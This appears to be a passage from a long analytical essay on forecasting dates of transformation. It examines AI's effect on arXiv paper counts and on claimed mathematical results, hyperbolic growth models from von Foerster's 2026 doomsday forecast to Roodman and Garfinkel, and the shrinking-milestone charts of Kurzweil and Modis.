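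Most of the increase came from a broad group of people rather than a handful of very prolific ones. In mathematics, about two-thirds of the growth came from more authors, and the rest from higher output per author and smaller teams. Single-author papers rose from 1,142 to 3,049.

A rise in the number of papers does not show how much the new papers contain. In Contaldi's own study, an AI model retrieved the data, ran the analysis and wrote the first draft under his direction in about 3.75 hours. He estimates that the same work would normally have taken him at least a week. A researcher who saves that much time may discover more, or may write up smaller findings that would not have been worth a week's work, and either would increase the number of papers.

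From 1 October 2026, arXiv limited each submitter to two new papers per calendar month. The Russian news site The Insider reports that arXiv calls the rule temporary and justifies it by saying that AI tools have removed the practical limit on how many papers one person can prepare. Thomas Dietterich, who chairs arXiv's editorial advisory council, said that a relatively small share of authors submit many poor papers and take up a disproportionate amount of the moderators' time. He may be right about the moderators' time, even though Contaldi finds that most of the growth does not come from these authors.

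The cap seems to have had little effect on the total at first. By 23 October the month's count had reached 31,672, already 14% more than in all of October 2025. Contaldi still excluded October from his fits because the month was incomplete and the rule had changed. If the cap starts to reduce the total, later counts will partly reflect arXiv's policy.

### Whether the additional papers are worse

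Most evidence about quality comes from studies of earlier language models. In *Scientific production in the era of Large Language Models*, Kusumegi, Yang and colleagues (2025) examined 2.1 million preprints posted between January 2018 and June 2024 on arXiv, bioRxiv (biology) and SSRN (social sciences). They trained a detector on abstracts written before 2023 and on versions of those abstracts rewritten by a language model. They dated each author's adoption of a language model to the first month in which one of the author's abstracts crossed the detector's threshold, then compared the author's output before and after with that of similar non-adopters. Adoption was associated with 36% more papers on arXiv, 53% more on bioRxiv and 60% more on SSRN. The increase ranged from 24% to 89% across groups of authors and was largest among researchers with Asian names at Asian institutions.

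The objection is that the rule for dating adoption tends to place it in busy months, which can create a jump in output where the language model had no effect. Suppose each abstract has a 10% chance of crossing the threshold, whether or not a model helped to write it. An author who submits one paper in a month then has a 10% chance of being counted as an adopter that month, while one who submits four has a 34% chance. According to Contaldi, a 2026 comment by Renault, Bergeaud and Bosquet found that the rule still produced a positive effect when they assigned adoption as a placebo. Kusumegi and colleagues had warned that the timing of adoption might depend on productivity, and did not claim to have established a cause.

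Contaldi's finding that growth outside computer science did not speed up before late 2025 adds only weak evidence against a large effect. Elazar and Antoniak (2026), in *LLM-Generated or Human-Written?*, estimated that language models generated around a fifth of ordinary computer science papers in 2025 (19% by one detection method and 23% by another). If a fifth of authors each wrote 36% more, total output would rise by only about 7%. Spread over three years, that rise would be hard to see in monthly counts that normally vary by about 5% around their trend.

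Kusumegi and colleagues also compared the complexity of the writing, measured by the length of sentences and words, with the chance that a preprint had been published in a peer-reviewed journal or conference by June 2024. More complex writing went with a higher chance of publication among papers without signs of AI assistance, but a lower chance among papers with them. Some of the preprints had had only a few months to get through peer review, but the same pattern appeared in reviewers' scores for 7,243 submissions to a machine-learning conference. Complex writing has therefore become a poor sign of substance, though this does not by itself establish that the average assisted paper is worse.

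Some signs of falling quality are more direct. ScienceAlert's *'AI Slop' Is Flooding Science Publishing* describes a study in the journal *Organization Science* that found a dramatic rise in submissions since 2022 and a drop in quality. The research institute Data & Society published a graph from arXiv's founder, Paul Ginsparg, showing that the server's rejection rate rose after 2023. Stricter moderation could account for part of that rise.

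### New mathematics in the surge

Some of the new papers contain real discoveries. In May 2026 OpenAI published a counterexample to the unit distance conjecture, which concerns how many pairs of points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart and had been open since 1946. According to The Decoder's *AI keeps cracking unsolved math problems, and mathematicians have mixed feelings*, human researchers adapted the proof's main technique within a week and used it to disprove another major conjecture. Such reuse is much better evidence of new knowledge than publication, because other mathematicians had to understand the method to apply it.

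It is less clear how common such results are. *The Gold Rush in AI4Math* (Jin, Ke and Sui, 2026) covers all 32,944 mathematics papers submitted to arXiv between 1 March and 20 August 2026, and used a language model to record what authors disclosed about their use of AI. In 1,712 papers, the authors credited AI with a substantive contribution, such as constructing a proof or checking one formally. The share of such papers rose from 1.4% in March to 14.1% in August. These figures miss any contributions that authors did not disclose.

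Monthly submissions rose by 1,199 between March and July, and the number of papers crediting AI with a substantive contribution rose by 397. Disclosed contributions of this kind can therefore explain at most about a third of the increase, and less if researchers would have written some of those papers without AI.

The papers with substantive AI use included 717 records of named open problems, and the language model labelled 510 of them as fully resolved. The labels rest on the papers' own descriptions. Nobody has checked the 510 proofs as a group, and an early trial suggests that many claimed results can be wrong. In February 2026 a group of mathematicians set AI systems ten unpublished research problems in a test called First Proof. The Sociable's *OpenAI submitted models to the hardest math test yet for AI* reports that the systems the group tried produced confident proofs for all ten,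 but only two held up under expert review. Jin and colleagues report a later result in which seven of ten solutions passed independent refereeing. The error rate was falling quickly, which makes it even harder to estimate how many of the claimed results are correct.

*Beyond Correctness* (2026), which presents a system for checking novelty, warns that models can generate theorems that are true and formally verified but not new. Searching a library of formalised mathematics will not catch all of them, because most published theorems have never been translated into the formal language. *Mathematical Discovery in the Wild* (2026), a report on AI-guided proofs about Banach spaces (a kind of infinite-dimensional space), treats its own claims of novelty as provisional until specialists have searched the literature.

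The amount published also depends on what is counted. In October 2026 OpenAI released 722 mathematical manuscripts from an unreleased model. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* notes that they belong to 372 families of related results, some containing alternative proofs or consequences of the main one. Counting families instead of manuscripts roughly halves the total. OpenAI put the collection on GitHub, a code-sharing site, so the release itself added nothing to arXiv's figures, though it may contain more new mathematics than thousands of ordinary submissions.

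Even a correct and new proof may leave mathematicians knowing little more than the answer. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up* describes AI-generated papers that are almost impossible for people to understand. It also reports that Anders Hansen and his colleagues studied OpenAI's proof concerning the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe fluid flow, and found that the computer-checked version did not match the written paper. Hansen thinks the checked version probably does solve the problem, so the solution may be sound even though the paper explains something else. In an open letter quoted in Mint's *OpenAI vs Mathematicians*, twenty-five leading mathematicians called problem-solving in general "only a tool and proxy" for understanding.

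### When an output count is good enough

A count of publications is the right measure for a forecast about publications. Rider was predicting how many shelves and cataloguers Yale would need, so it made sense for him to count volumes. Similarly, arXiv's moderators have to process 40,000 submissions whether or not they contain anything new.

A publication count can stand in for knowledge only if the work behind a typical paper, the standard for accepting it, and the share of papers that repeat old results all stay about the same, or if someone measures the changes and corrects for them. Assuming that they stay the same is reasonable for a single established field over a few years, but poor for the three centuries covered by Price's counts. In mathematics in 2026, the assumption fails within months. Contaldi concludes that publication counts from after late 2025 are no longer comparable with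 earlier ones in the affected fields.

Refereed tests such as First Proof avoid several of these problems, because the organisers choose the questions in advance and experts check the answers. A rising score is good evidence that AI systems are getting better at solving questions of that type. It does not measure whether mathematicians understand the solutions or whether anyone outside mathematics can use them. Forecasting a technical effect requires a measure of the effect itself, such as the number of transistors on a chip, and does not require a count of papers.

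## Growth curves that reach infinity, and the forecast for 13 November 2026

Premise 3 is that the law of growth will hold until the predicted date. An exponential curve never reaches infinity, so a forecaster who uses one has to decide what level would bring a transformation and find the date when the curve reaches it. With a singular curve, the forecaster can use the date at which the formula reaches infinity. Several writers have fitted singular curves to the world's population and economic output, and got dates between 2026 and the 2050s.

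### The equation and its regimes

One equation covers both steady and singular growth:

dA/dt = kA^r

Here A is the size of the quantity, dA/dt is the speed at which it grows, and k is a positive constant. The exponent r determines how strongly the speed depends on the size. Growth is linear when r = 0 and exponential when r = 1. When r is above 1, doubling the quantity more than doubles its speed, so the percentage growth rate rises and each doubling takes less time than the one before.

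If r = 2 and the first doubling takes 100 years, the second takes 50, because the quantity has to grow by twice as much but grows four times as fast. The third takes 25, and so on. The sum 100 + 50 + 25 + … approaches 200, so infinitely many doublings fit into 200 years, at the end of which the formula reaches infinity. The curve is a hyperbola, A = 1 / (k(t* − t)), where t* is the singular date. The next doubling always takes half of the time remaining before t*.

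The date depends heavily on the exponent. Each doubling takes 2^(1 − r) times as long as the previous one. With a first doubling of 100 years, the formula reaches infinity after 341 years if r = 1.5 and after 1,493 years if r = 1.1. A forecaster who knows the current doubling time exactly but is unsure of r can be wrong by centuries.

Ord gives a condition that also covers growth laws other than powers of A. If the speed is some function f(A), a small gain dA takes dA / f(A) years. Adding up the time for every gain from the starting size A₀ to infinity gives

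t* = ∫ dA / f(A), taken from A₀ to ∞.

If f(A) is always positive, the quantity reaches infinity on a definite date if and only if this integral is finite. For powers of A, the integral is finite exactly when the exponent r is above 1, so all super-exponential growth in that family is singular.

Ord's counterexample from outside the family is f(A) = A log A. The percentage growth rate is then log A, which rises without limit, so growth is super-exponential. But the integral is infinite, so A is finite on every date. The logarithm of A grows exponentially, so the number of digits in A doubles at regular intervals. If A takes 20 years to go from 10 to 100, it takes another 20 to reach 10,000 and another 20 to reach 100 million. He suggests this could happen if A is a number of researchers and each contributes in proportion to the logarithm of the total, because researchers benefit slightly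 from one another's work.

The two kinds of growth can be hard to tell apart in data. As A rises from a million to a billion, log A increases by 50%, and so does A to the power 0.059. An analyst who fitted a power law to such a series would get r = 1.06 and a finite date for reaching infinity, even though the actual curve never reaches infinity in finite time.

### Why the feedback cycle has to shrink

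These equations assume that every gain immediately starts to produce further gains, but actual feedback happens in rounds. A child takes years to become a parent, and engineers have to build a new machine before it can help them design the next. Ord calls the length of a round the generation time. He is writing about AI systems that improve their successors, but the mathematics applies to any feedback.

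If every round takes at least a year, at most ten rounds fit into a decade. Each adds a finite amount, so the total is finite. For example, a quantity that starts at 10 and gains the square of its current size in each round grows to 110, then 12,210, then about 149 million. This growth is super-exponential, but the quantity is finite at every date. The continuous version of the same rule, dA/dt = A², reaches infinity a tenth of the way through the first round.

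For singular growth, the rounds must shorten so quickly that infinitely many fit into a finite time. Rounds of two years, one year, six months and so on take four years altogether, as in a model of computers designing faster computers that Ray Solomonoff published in 1985. Rounds of 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 of a year and so on shrink too slowly, because their total length grows without limit. If the rounds shorten fast enough, the size of the gains hardly matters, and Ord proves that adding 1 in every round is enough to reach infinity.

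A falling doubling time is therefore weaker evidence than it seems, because doublings can come faster when each round achieves more, even if the rounds get no shorter. Ord thinks it highly unlikely that rounds can get arbitrarily close to zero length. If he is right, every singular curve stops describing reality before the date at which it reaches infinity. For a human population, where a round is a generation of about 25 years, that would happen decades before the date.

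### Von Foerster's doomsday

In November 1960 Heinz von Foerster, a physicist at the University of Illinois, published an article in Science with his colleagues Patricia Mora and Lawrence Amiot. They predicted that if the human population kept growing as it had for two thousand years, it would approach infinity on Friday, 13 November 2026.

In the models biologists usually used, animals in a limited space compete for food, so the growth rate falls as their numbers rise, and the population levels off. Von Foerster and his colleagues argued that people are different because they can communicate and form coalitions. A population that cooperates closely enough resembles a single player in a game against nature. A larger coalition is more versatile, so they proposed that the growth rate rises with the number of people. This makes r greater than 1 in the equation above.

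They tested the idea on 24 estimates of world population, from the time of Christ to 1958, after discarding those that seemed merely to repeat one another. The curve that fitted best was

N = 179 billion / (2026.87 − t)^0.990

where N is the number of people and t is the year. The exponent of 0.990 corresponds to r = 2.01, so this is almost exactly the hyperbola of the doubling example. The estimates deviated from the curve by about 7% on average.

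The fit placed the singularity between 2021 and 2032, with a stated error of 5.5 years either way. The choice of a particular Friday was a joke. The fitted date, 2026.87, does fall in mid-November, but Yakovenko (2025) points out in *The End of Hyperbolic Growth in Human Population and CO2 Emissions* that 13 November was also von Foerster's birthday.

The three also calculated how accurately earlier generations could have predicted the date. Using the evidence of their own times, Charlemagne could have predicted it to within 300 years, Elizabeth I to within 110, Napoleon to within 30, and the scientists of 1960 to within about ten. The errors shrink as the date gets closer, and each is between 14% and 26% of the time that then remained, so the smaller errors are not growing confirmation of the forecast. The calculations also assume that the formula is correct, so they measure how precisely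 the data fix the date (premise 4), not whether the growth will continue (premise 3).

The fit was also worse than it looked. The formula gives a population of about 95 million for the year 1. A later paper, Johansen and Sornette's *Finite-time singularity in the dynamics of the world population* (2001), puts the population two thousand years ago at about 300 million and says it took more than 1,600 years to double. Under the formula, the population grows more than fourfold over the same 1,600 years. The 7% agreement therefore depended on which ancient estimates were in the literature in 1960. Extended backwards, the curve places the first human being some 200 billion years ago, long before the universe existed, as its inventors admitted.

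### Reactions and results

Science News' *Humanity to Annihilate Itself on Nov. 13, 2026* (1960) stated the forecast in its headline without a condition, but Time's *Doomsday in 2026 A.D* (1960) explained that von Foerster did not really believe in an infinite population and was using the equation to draw attention to a growth rate that kept rising. He thought technology would keep pace with the population, so people would not starve but would be "squeezed to death". He wanted a control mechanism, a "peoplo-stat", to keep the population at a chosen level, and mentioned heavy taxes on families with more than two children as one method.

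Critics soon wrote to *Science*, which printed their letters and a reply from von Foerster's group over eleven pages of a March issue as *Doomsday* (Robertson, Bond and colleagues, 1961). The demographer Ansley Coale followed in June with *Population Density and Growth*. The underlying disagreement was about method. Demographers forecast population from the fertility and mortality of each age group, and they generally expected growth to stabilise. Von Foerster's group treated humanity as a whole and expected its growth rate to keep rising because people could enlarge their own resources.

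In 1962 the group replied again under the title *"Projections" versus "Forecasts" in Human Population Studies*, which is included in Umpleby's list *Papers on World Population*. Demographers use the word projection for what follows from stated assumptions, and forecast for what somebody expects to happen. As a projection, the doomsday formula cannot be refuted by the population of 2026, because its condition was that growth would continue as before. But anyone who uses the formula to argue that an upheaval is near is treating it as a forecast, and can compare it with what happened:

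| Mid-year | Formula | United Nations estimate | Estimate relative to formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1960 | 2.8 billion | 3.0 billion | 7% above |
| 1990 | 5.1 billion | 5.3 billion | 4% above |
| 2000 | 7.0 billion | 6.2 billion | 12% below |
| 2025 | 131 billion | 8.2 billion | 94% below |

For three decades the formula did well, and population ran ahead of it, which its critics had not expected. A 1975 check in Science was titled *Is Doomsday on Target?*, and Umpleby published another in 1987, *World Population: Still Ahead of Schedule*. Brad Willms reported in *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026; Is it Really Coming?* that population was still ahead of the formula at the halfway point in 1994. More recent United Nations estimates show that it was about level with the formula by then and has fallen further behind ever since. In 2026, the year for which the formula predicts an infinite population,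 the world has about 8.3 billion people.

The demographers' method was more accurate over the longer range. In 1958 the United Nations projected a population of about 6.3 billion for 2000, within a few percent of the actual figure.

### Why the population left the curve

The law failed earlier than the totals in the table suggest. Under the formula, the yearly growth rate is 99% divided by the number of years left until the singular date. In the late 1960s that rate was about 1.7%, but the population was growing by about 2.1% a year, so it got ahead of the formula. From the mid-1970s the actual rate was lower than the formula's. When Umpleby found the population still ahead in 1987, the formula required growth of 2.5% and the actual rate was about 1.8%. The lead from the earlier, faster growth lasted until the mid-1990s, so the break was visible in the growth rate almost twenty years before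 it was visible in the total.

By 2001 the growth rate had fallen to 1.2%, according to NCPA, an American think tank. The formula required 3.9%.

Death rates had fallen first. Vaccines, antibiotics, cleaner water and better food supplies kept more children alive, while families in most of the world still had as many as before, so population growth sped up. Then birth rates fell, from about five children per woman in the early 1960s to about 2.2 today. As more children survived, parents needed fewer births to have the family they wanted. Contraception became easier to get, girls stayed at school for longer, and children in cities cost more to raise and contributed less work than children on farms.

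This contradicted a central assumption of the 1960 argument. Von Foerster and his colleagues assumed that a population's growth rate reflected its standard of living, so that more people meant better technology, better lives and faster growth. Since then, the countries with the highest living standards have tended to have the fewest children. The "adequate technology" the group had confidently expected did arrive, and food production has grown faster than the population, but families used the gains to raise fewer children and spend more on each. The average family is now close to the size that von Foerster wanted his peoplo-stat to enforce, and most countries reached that size without heavy taxes on third children.

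The formula would have failed before its forecast date even if birth rates had not fallen. The highest birth rates ever recorded for whole countries are around six births a year for every hundred people. From about 2010 the formula required growth of more than 6% a year, so the world's population would have grown too slowly even if every country had matched those birth rates and nobody had died. This illustrates Ord's point about generation times, since technology had not shortened the years between birth and parenthood.

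NCPA credits the scientist Edward Deevey, a contemporary of von Foerster, with predicting in 1960 that population growth would level off. Deevey described three surges in population, after the first tools, the start of farming and the scientific-industrial revolution. The first two had each ended in a plateau, and he expected the third to do the same. Both men had drawn on human history as a whole, and in 1960 the recent figures fitted von Foerster's view better.

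### Refitting the curve

When an extrapolated date starts to look doubtful, analysts can fit the curve again and get a later one. Johansen and Sornette found that the growth rates of both population and the economy were consistent with a singularity in 2052, give or take ten years. That range starts in 2042, a decade after the 1960 forecast's range ends, so at least one of the two stated margins of error was much too small. They read the singular date as a transition to qualitatively new behaviour, smoothed out by the limits of a finite world, and did not expect infinity either. They thought that humanity might already have entered this transition.

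They also tried fixing the singularity at 2030, 2040 and 2050, using data up to 2000. Yakovenko reports that the formula's exponents were 0.88, 1.01 and 1.14 respectively, and he considers the differences too small to distinguish given the scatter of the data. So even with two thousand years of records, the date was uncertain by at least twenty years, as long as the period that counts as near-term.

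Yakovenko, a physicist at the University of Maryland, applied a graphical test to population figures from 10,000 BCE to 2023. If a population grows hyperbolically, one divided by the population falls in a straight line and reaches zero on the singular date. He found such a line between 1800 and 2000, which would reach zero in 2030. The line does not extend through all of history, although von Foerster had thought it did. Until about 3000 BCE the population grew exponentially, multiplying by 2.7 every 2,800 years. It then grew super-exponentially but slowly, on a curve that would have reached infinity around the year 3130. Around 1700, the speed of growth at a given population size roughly quadrupled. Yakovenko attributes the change to the Industrial Revolution and fossil fuels.

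After 2000 the points bend away from the line. To describe this, he replaced the time remaining, t* − t, with the square root of (t* − t)² + 32². The two are almost equal far from 2030, but in 2030 the new expression is 32 instead of zero. The population therefore peaks that year, at 8.23 billion by his estimate, and then declines in a mirror image of its rise. He argues that growth on a timescale shorter than a human lifespan is impossible, so the acceleration must stop when the time remaining becomes comparable to a lifespan.

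The peak is already in doubt. Yakovenko cites a World Bank figure of 8.06 billion for 2023. The world adds about 70 million people a year, so the population passes the formula's maximum of 8.23 billion around the end of 2025, more than four years before the formula's peak in 2030. The formula also makes the population fall to 5.82 billion by 2062, an average loss of 75 million people a year. That fall comes from the symmetry of the chosen expression, which contains no information about births or deaths. The United Nations forecast, which does include that information, puts the peak in the mid-2080s. Yakovenko answers that the UN has been moving its predicted peak closer and that a delay of a decade or two would be minuscule on the scale of human history. That is true, but twenty years is a large error in a forecast that the peak is near.

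### From population to world output

The stronger version of the argument concerns economic output, which, unlike population, has no obvious biological limit. It rests on a mechanism that Michael Kremer set out in *Population Growth and Technological Change* (1993). If each person has the same small chance of inventing something, a population twice as large produces twice as many ideas. Everyone can use an idea at once, unlike a field or a plough, so technology improves at a percentage rate proportional to the population.

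Kremer assumed that for most of history extra food led to extra people, so income per person stayed near subsistence and population rose with technology. The population's growth rate is then proportional to its size, which gives dN/dt = cN², with r = 2, the same law von Foerster had derived from cooperation. Ord recounts that Kremer found growth rates had been roughly proportional to population over the last million years.

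Kremer also tested his theory without fitting a curve. Rising seas at the end of the last ice age cut the Americas, Australia and Tasmania off from the Old World and from one another. If his theory is right, the larger populations should then have advanced faster. By 1500, when Europeans began to reconnect these regions, the Old World was the most advanced and most densely populated, followed by the Americas, Australia and Tasmania, which is also their order by size. This fits the theory, but with only four cases, the ranking could also reflect differences in climate or in the plants and animals available for farming.

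The mechanism does not imply infinite growth today. In Kremer's own model, growth slows once rising incomes lead people to have fewer children. Diminishing returns to research could weaken the feedback further. Ord summarises a 1995 theory by the economist Charles Jones in which new ideas get harder to find as technology advances. In that theory, a constant population cannot sustain even exponential growth in technology.

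In *Long-Term Growth as a Sequence of Exponential Modes* (2000), Robin Hanson fitted the same long history, two million years of world output, with three successive modes of steady growth, which he called hunting, farming and industry. Output doubled about every 224,000 years under hunting and every 900 years under farming. In each mode, output grew roughly a hundred times as fast as in the one before, and it multiplied by a few hundred before the next mode took over. Hanson thought this weakly suggested that another mode might appear within a century, with a doubling time measured in days.

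"Weakly" is accurate, since the pattern consists of two transitions. His account also lacks the main attraction of a singular curve, which is that the curve itself supplies a date. Growth between transitions is steady and does not indicate when the next mode will begin, so the date depends on assuming that each mode multiplies output by a similar amount. Writers have also derived dates from other sequences of past turning points, but those methods have their own problems.

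David Roodman returned to a continuous curve in *Modeling the Human Trajectory* (2020), but added random shocks that push output up or down. In his model, the growth rate also depends on the current level of output, as in dA/dt = kA^r. A shock that enlarges the economy also makes it grow faster afterward, so its effects last. Because the model produces a range of possible paths, Roodman could measure how surprising each period of history was given the periods before it. When he fitted the model to world output from 10,000 BCE to 2019, the median date at which output became infinite was 2047.

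That date was 27 years away when Roodman published it, slightly too far to count as near-term here. He took the infinity as a sign that the growth of the world economy may be unstable, not as a literal prediction. When he added natural resources that production uses up, the economy in his simulations could also collapse. The spread of dates covers random shocks within the model but not the chance that the relation between the economy's size and its growth has changed. It may have changed, since growth was surprisingly fast during the Industrial Revolution and surprisingly slow in recent decades, judged by the model.

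### Whether there was a hyperbola at all

Ben Garfinkel questioned the evidence behind all these curves in *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?* (2020). His first objection is that the ancient data are largely guesses. Scholars estimate world output in 5000 BCE by multiplying a rough population figure by an assumed income per person. Published estimates of the population in 10,000 BCE range from one million to ten million. A curve fitted to such a series therefore partly reflects the assumptions of its compilers.

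His second objection is that other curves fit about as well. The growth rate could have been roughly constant for thousands of years and then jumped once, at the Industrial Revolution. A hyperbola through the same points would look convincing, because growth was slow for a very long time and then fast. But the forecasts differ, because a growth rate that rises with the size of the economy should rise again as the economy expands, while a one-time jump gives no reason to expect another.

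The fits described above differ on this. Yakovenko finds a definite change of regime in the population figures near 1700, but Scott Alexander's *1960* (2019) presents the Industrial Revolution as part of one smooth pattern. He plotted the doubling time of the world economy against the number of years left until 2020, on logarithmic axes, and found a nearly straight line from ancient times to about 1960, with no visible break at industrialisation. In his account, which draws on conversations with the AI researcher Paul Christiano, the use of the gains changed at industrialisation, from supporting more people to raising incomes.

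Garfinkel's objections show that the records are too poor to establish the law that a date in the twenty-first century depends on. They do not show that growth was never hyperbolic. Growth was clearly much faster in 1900 than in 1500, and faster in 1500 than in the Stone Age, so some acceleration in the strict sense did take place.

### The break around 1960 and the part of machines

Alexander mainly discusses why the economy's doubling time stopped falling around 1960, when, in his phrase, the singularity was cancelled. World output grew by about 5% a year in the 1960s and has grown by about 3% a year recently, so its doubling time has lengthened from 14 years to 23. He explains this with the mechanism that Kremer and von Foerster relied on, in which a growing population supplies more inventors. Once population growth slowed, he argues, the supply of ideas could no longer accelerate.

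The graph exaggerates the sharpness of the break. Its logarithmic axis shows the time left until 2020, which shrinks from 60 years to 10 between 1960 and 2010, so those fifty years of steady growth take up a wide stretch of the axis and visibly depart from the line. If the axis counted back from 2100, the same years would run from 140 to 90 and take up about a quarter of the width. The choice of 2020 was arbitrary, as he acknowledged. The slowdown itself also appears in the yearly growth rates, so it doesn't depend on the graph.

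Alexander's explanation is plausible but incomplete. The number of researchers kept growing much faster than the population after 1960, as countries sent more people to university and paid more of them to do research. If technological progress depended only on the number of inventors, it should have kept accelerating for decades. It did not, so his explanation also requires ideas to get harder to find. Bloom and his co-authors found that they do in the study of research productivity described earlier, at least when they measured ideas in percentage improvements.

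If the feedback broke because wealth stopped producing more people, Alexander suggests that AI could restore it by giving wealth another way to produce inventors. A richer economy could buy more machines that do research, their discoveries would make it richer still, and growth would no longer depend on how many children people want. This argument for taking singular growth seriously does not rely on guesses about ancient output. However, it also means that the old curve cannot supply the date. A hyperbola fitted to growth that depended on human population cannot be used to predict when machines will be able to do the work of researchers, how much each will cost, or how quickly new ideas will become harder to find.

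The new loop would also have a generation time. It could run much faster than the human one, because machines do not take twenty-five years to mature. But it could reach infinity on a definite date only if there were no minimum time for building a factory or running an experiment.

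## Lists of milestones that seem to converge on a date

A forecaster can also derive a date from a list of historical events. If the gaps between major events, such as the origin of life, the invention of writing and the arrival of the computer, keep shrinking in a regular way, the forecaster can calculate when they will reach zero. This version of the argument doesn't need estimates of ancient population or output, but somebody has to decide which events count.

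### Kurzweil's law and its chart

*The Law of Accelerating Returns* (Kurzweil, 2001) argues that progress speeds up through positive feedback. Each stage of an evolutionary process, whether biological or technological, produces better methods, which help create the next stage. As a technology becomes more cost-effective, it attracts more resources, and the growth rate itself rises. Any particular method eventually runs out of potential, but a new one takes over in what Kurzweil calls a paradigm shift. His most concrete evidence is a series of 49 calculators and computers. Their speed per dollar grew at an increasing rate, doubling every three years between 1910 and 1950, every two years until 1966, and every year by 2001.

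He then extends the law to all of history. The first steps of life took billions of years, the first technological steps took tens of thousands, and by the year 1000 a paradigm shift took only a century or two. In 2001 he estimated that the rate of progress was doubling every decade, so the next 25 years would bring as much progress as a century at the 2001 rate. He seems to have counted each decade at the rate reached at its end (10 × 2 + 10 × 4 + 5 × 8 = 100). If the rate grew smoothly, that much progress would take about 30 years. The 25 years ended in January 2026, but nobody can check the forecast because he gave no unit for progress.

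Ray Kurzweil's 2005 book *The Singularity Is Near* includes a chart called "Countdown to Singularity", which plots a single series of major events. The horizontal axis shows how long ago each event happened, and the vertical axis shows how long it took for the next one to follow. Both axes are logarithmic, and the points fall close to a straight line running down towards the present. Another chart in the book combines events from 15 lists.

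In the book, Kurzweil predicts that by 2029 a machine will pass a Turing test, in which a judge has to tell it apart from a person by conversation alone, and that the Singularity, a rupture in human history, will follow in 2045. Neither date comes from these charts. According to AI Impacts' *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near* (2015), the later date seems to rest largely on extrapolating computer hardware and on a guess about how much computation it would take to disrupt society. Kurzweil repeated both dates in a 2024 sequel.

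### A hyperbola through the events

Two Russian researchers, Alexander Panov and Andrey Korotayev, looked for the date in the events themselves. Panov compiled 20 turning points, from the origin of life to the collapse of the Communist bloc. In *The 21st Century Singularity and its Big History Implications*, Korotayev analysed a series of events from Kurzweil's book, many of which came from the physicist and forecaster Theodore Modis. The method takes the gap between each event and the next, inverts it to get a rate in events per year, and fits a hyperbola to the rates. Bellina, De Marzo and Loreto (2025), in *Modelling Singularities in Macroevolution*, give the published results, where t is the year:

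- Kurzweil–Modis list: rate = 2.054 / (2029 − t)
- Panov's list: rate = 1.886 / (2027 − t)

Under the first formula, each gap is about half the time left until 2029. An event 1,000 years before 2029 is followed by another about 490 years later, then another after 250 years, and so on, which gives infinitely many events by 2029.

The two dates are only two years apart, but people disagree about what they mean. As Bellina and colleagues describe the debate, Korotayev is among those who think growth must slow down before such a date, while Panov and Kurzweil take it as a sign of a coming transition. So even an exact date would not settle premise 5.

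### Whether recent events only seem more frequent

People remember more about the recent past, so they may list more events from it. Modis raised this objection to his own work in 2012 and repeats it in *Complexity in the Wake of Artificial Intelligence* (2025). Someone had told him that Facebook was as important as the Internet and should be on his list. He wondered whether Thomas Edison or people a thousand years from now would agree. He added that fading memory alone could explain the whole exponential pattern.

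He replies that people are likely to remember the most important events long afterward. His forecasts also depend mainly on the six milestones since the Renaissance, and he thinks that period is too short for people to have forgotten any others.

This deals with forgetting, but not with how Modis groups events. The table in Modis (2026), *The Rise and Possible Decline of Societal Complexity*, has a single milestone for the printing press and the scientific method, which are more than 150 years apart, but four for the 120 years from 1903 to 2023: modern physics; nuclear energy with DNA and the transistor; the Internet with genome sequencing; and AI, which now includes social media. If he had grouped recent events as coarsely as those of the Renaissance, most of the recent shrinkage in the intervals between milestones would disappear.

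The pattern also depends on the subject of the list. Korotayev (2024), in *Complexity growth patterns in the Big History*, finds that cosmic evolution slowed for a few billion years after the Big Bang, so the gaps between events in a cosmologist's list of early events would widen.

### How independent the lists are

The main reply to the charge of selection is that many lists agree. *Forecasting the Growth of Complexity and Change* (Modis, 2002) combined 302 events from 13 lists, whose compilers included the astronomer Carl Sagan, *Encyclopaedia Britannica* and the American Museum of Natural History. Thirteen compilers who worked separately are unlikely to share the same odd view of history.

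The 13 lists are less independent than they appear. One is Modis's own, and he assigned the dates to another, which the biochemist Paul Boyer supplied. Apart from Modis's own list, only Sagan's covers the twentieth century, and Modis considers its dates distorted because Sagan fitted the whole history of the universe into a one-year calendar. Modis says he included his own list partly because he needed data for that century. The lists therefore provide little check on one another for the period when the gaps between milestones shrink to decades.

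Modis also combined the lists in ways that make them look more alike. He scaled each list to give the same total change over the same period, and grouped the events into intervals chosen so that each would contain one cluster. His 2025 study uses only four full lists: Sagan's, Boyer's, one he compiled with a colleague, and one he got from ChatGPT and edited. Four other scientists suggested a few additions after seeing his list.

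Panov's list is a better check, but it shares many standard turning points with the others, such as the Cambrian explosion, the extinction of the dinosaurs, writing and the printing press. This agreement shows that educated people in the late twentieth century had a similar picture of history. If they all included too many recent events, averaging their lists would preserve the error.

### An axis that ends at the present

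In The Technium, Kevin Kelly objected to the axes of "Countdown to Singularity". He argued that on a log–log graph that counts back from now, the singularity always appears to be "just about now". The journalist Kevin Drum, in *The Singularity* (Washington Monthly, 2005), asked why Kurzweil expected the singularity to be forty years away when the line on his chart led to the present.

To see how this happens, suppose a historian chooses the eleven dates below. The table shows them as seen first from 2026 and then from the year 800, when only the first seven had happened.

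| Date of event | Years to next event | Years before 2026 | Gap as share of that time | Years before 800 | Gap as share of that time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 98,000 BCE | 70,000 | 100,026 | 70% | 98,800 | 71% |
| 28,000 BCE | 20,000 | 30,026 | 67% | 28,800 | 69% |
| 8000 BCE | 5,000 | 10,026 | 50% | 8,800 | 57% |
| 3000 BCE | 2,500 | 5,026 | 50% | 3,800 | 66% |
| 500 BCE | 800 | 2,526 | 32% | 1,300 | 62% |
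| 300 | 400 | 1,726 | 23% | 500 | 80% |
| 700 | 700 | 1,326 | 53% | 100 | – |
| 1400 | 400 | 626 | 64% | – | – |
| 1800 | 150 | 226 | 66% | – | – |
| 1950 | 50 | 76 | 66% | – | – |
| 2000 | – | 26 | – | – | – |

On logarithmic axes, a straight line accounts for 97% of the variation in the gaps between milestones when time is counted back from 2026, and more than 99% when it is counted back from 800. Someone living in 800 could therefore have used the same events to argue that history was converging on their own time.

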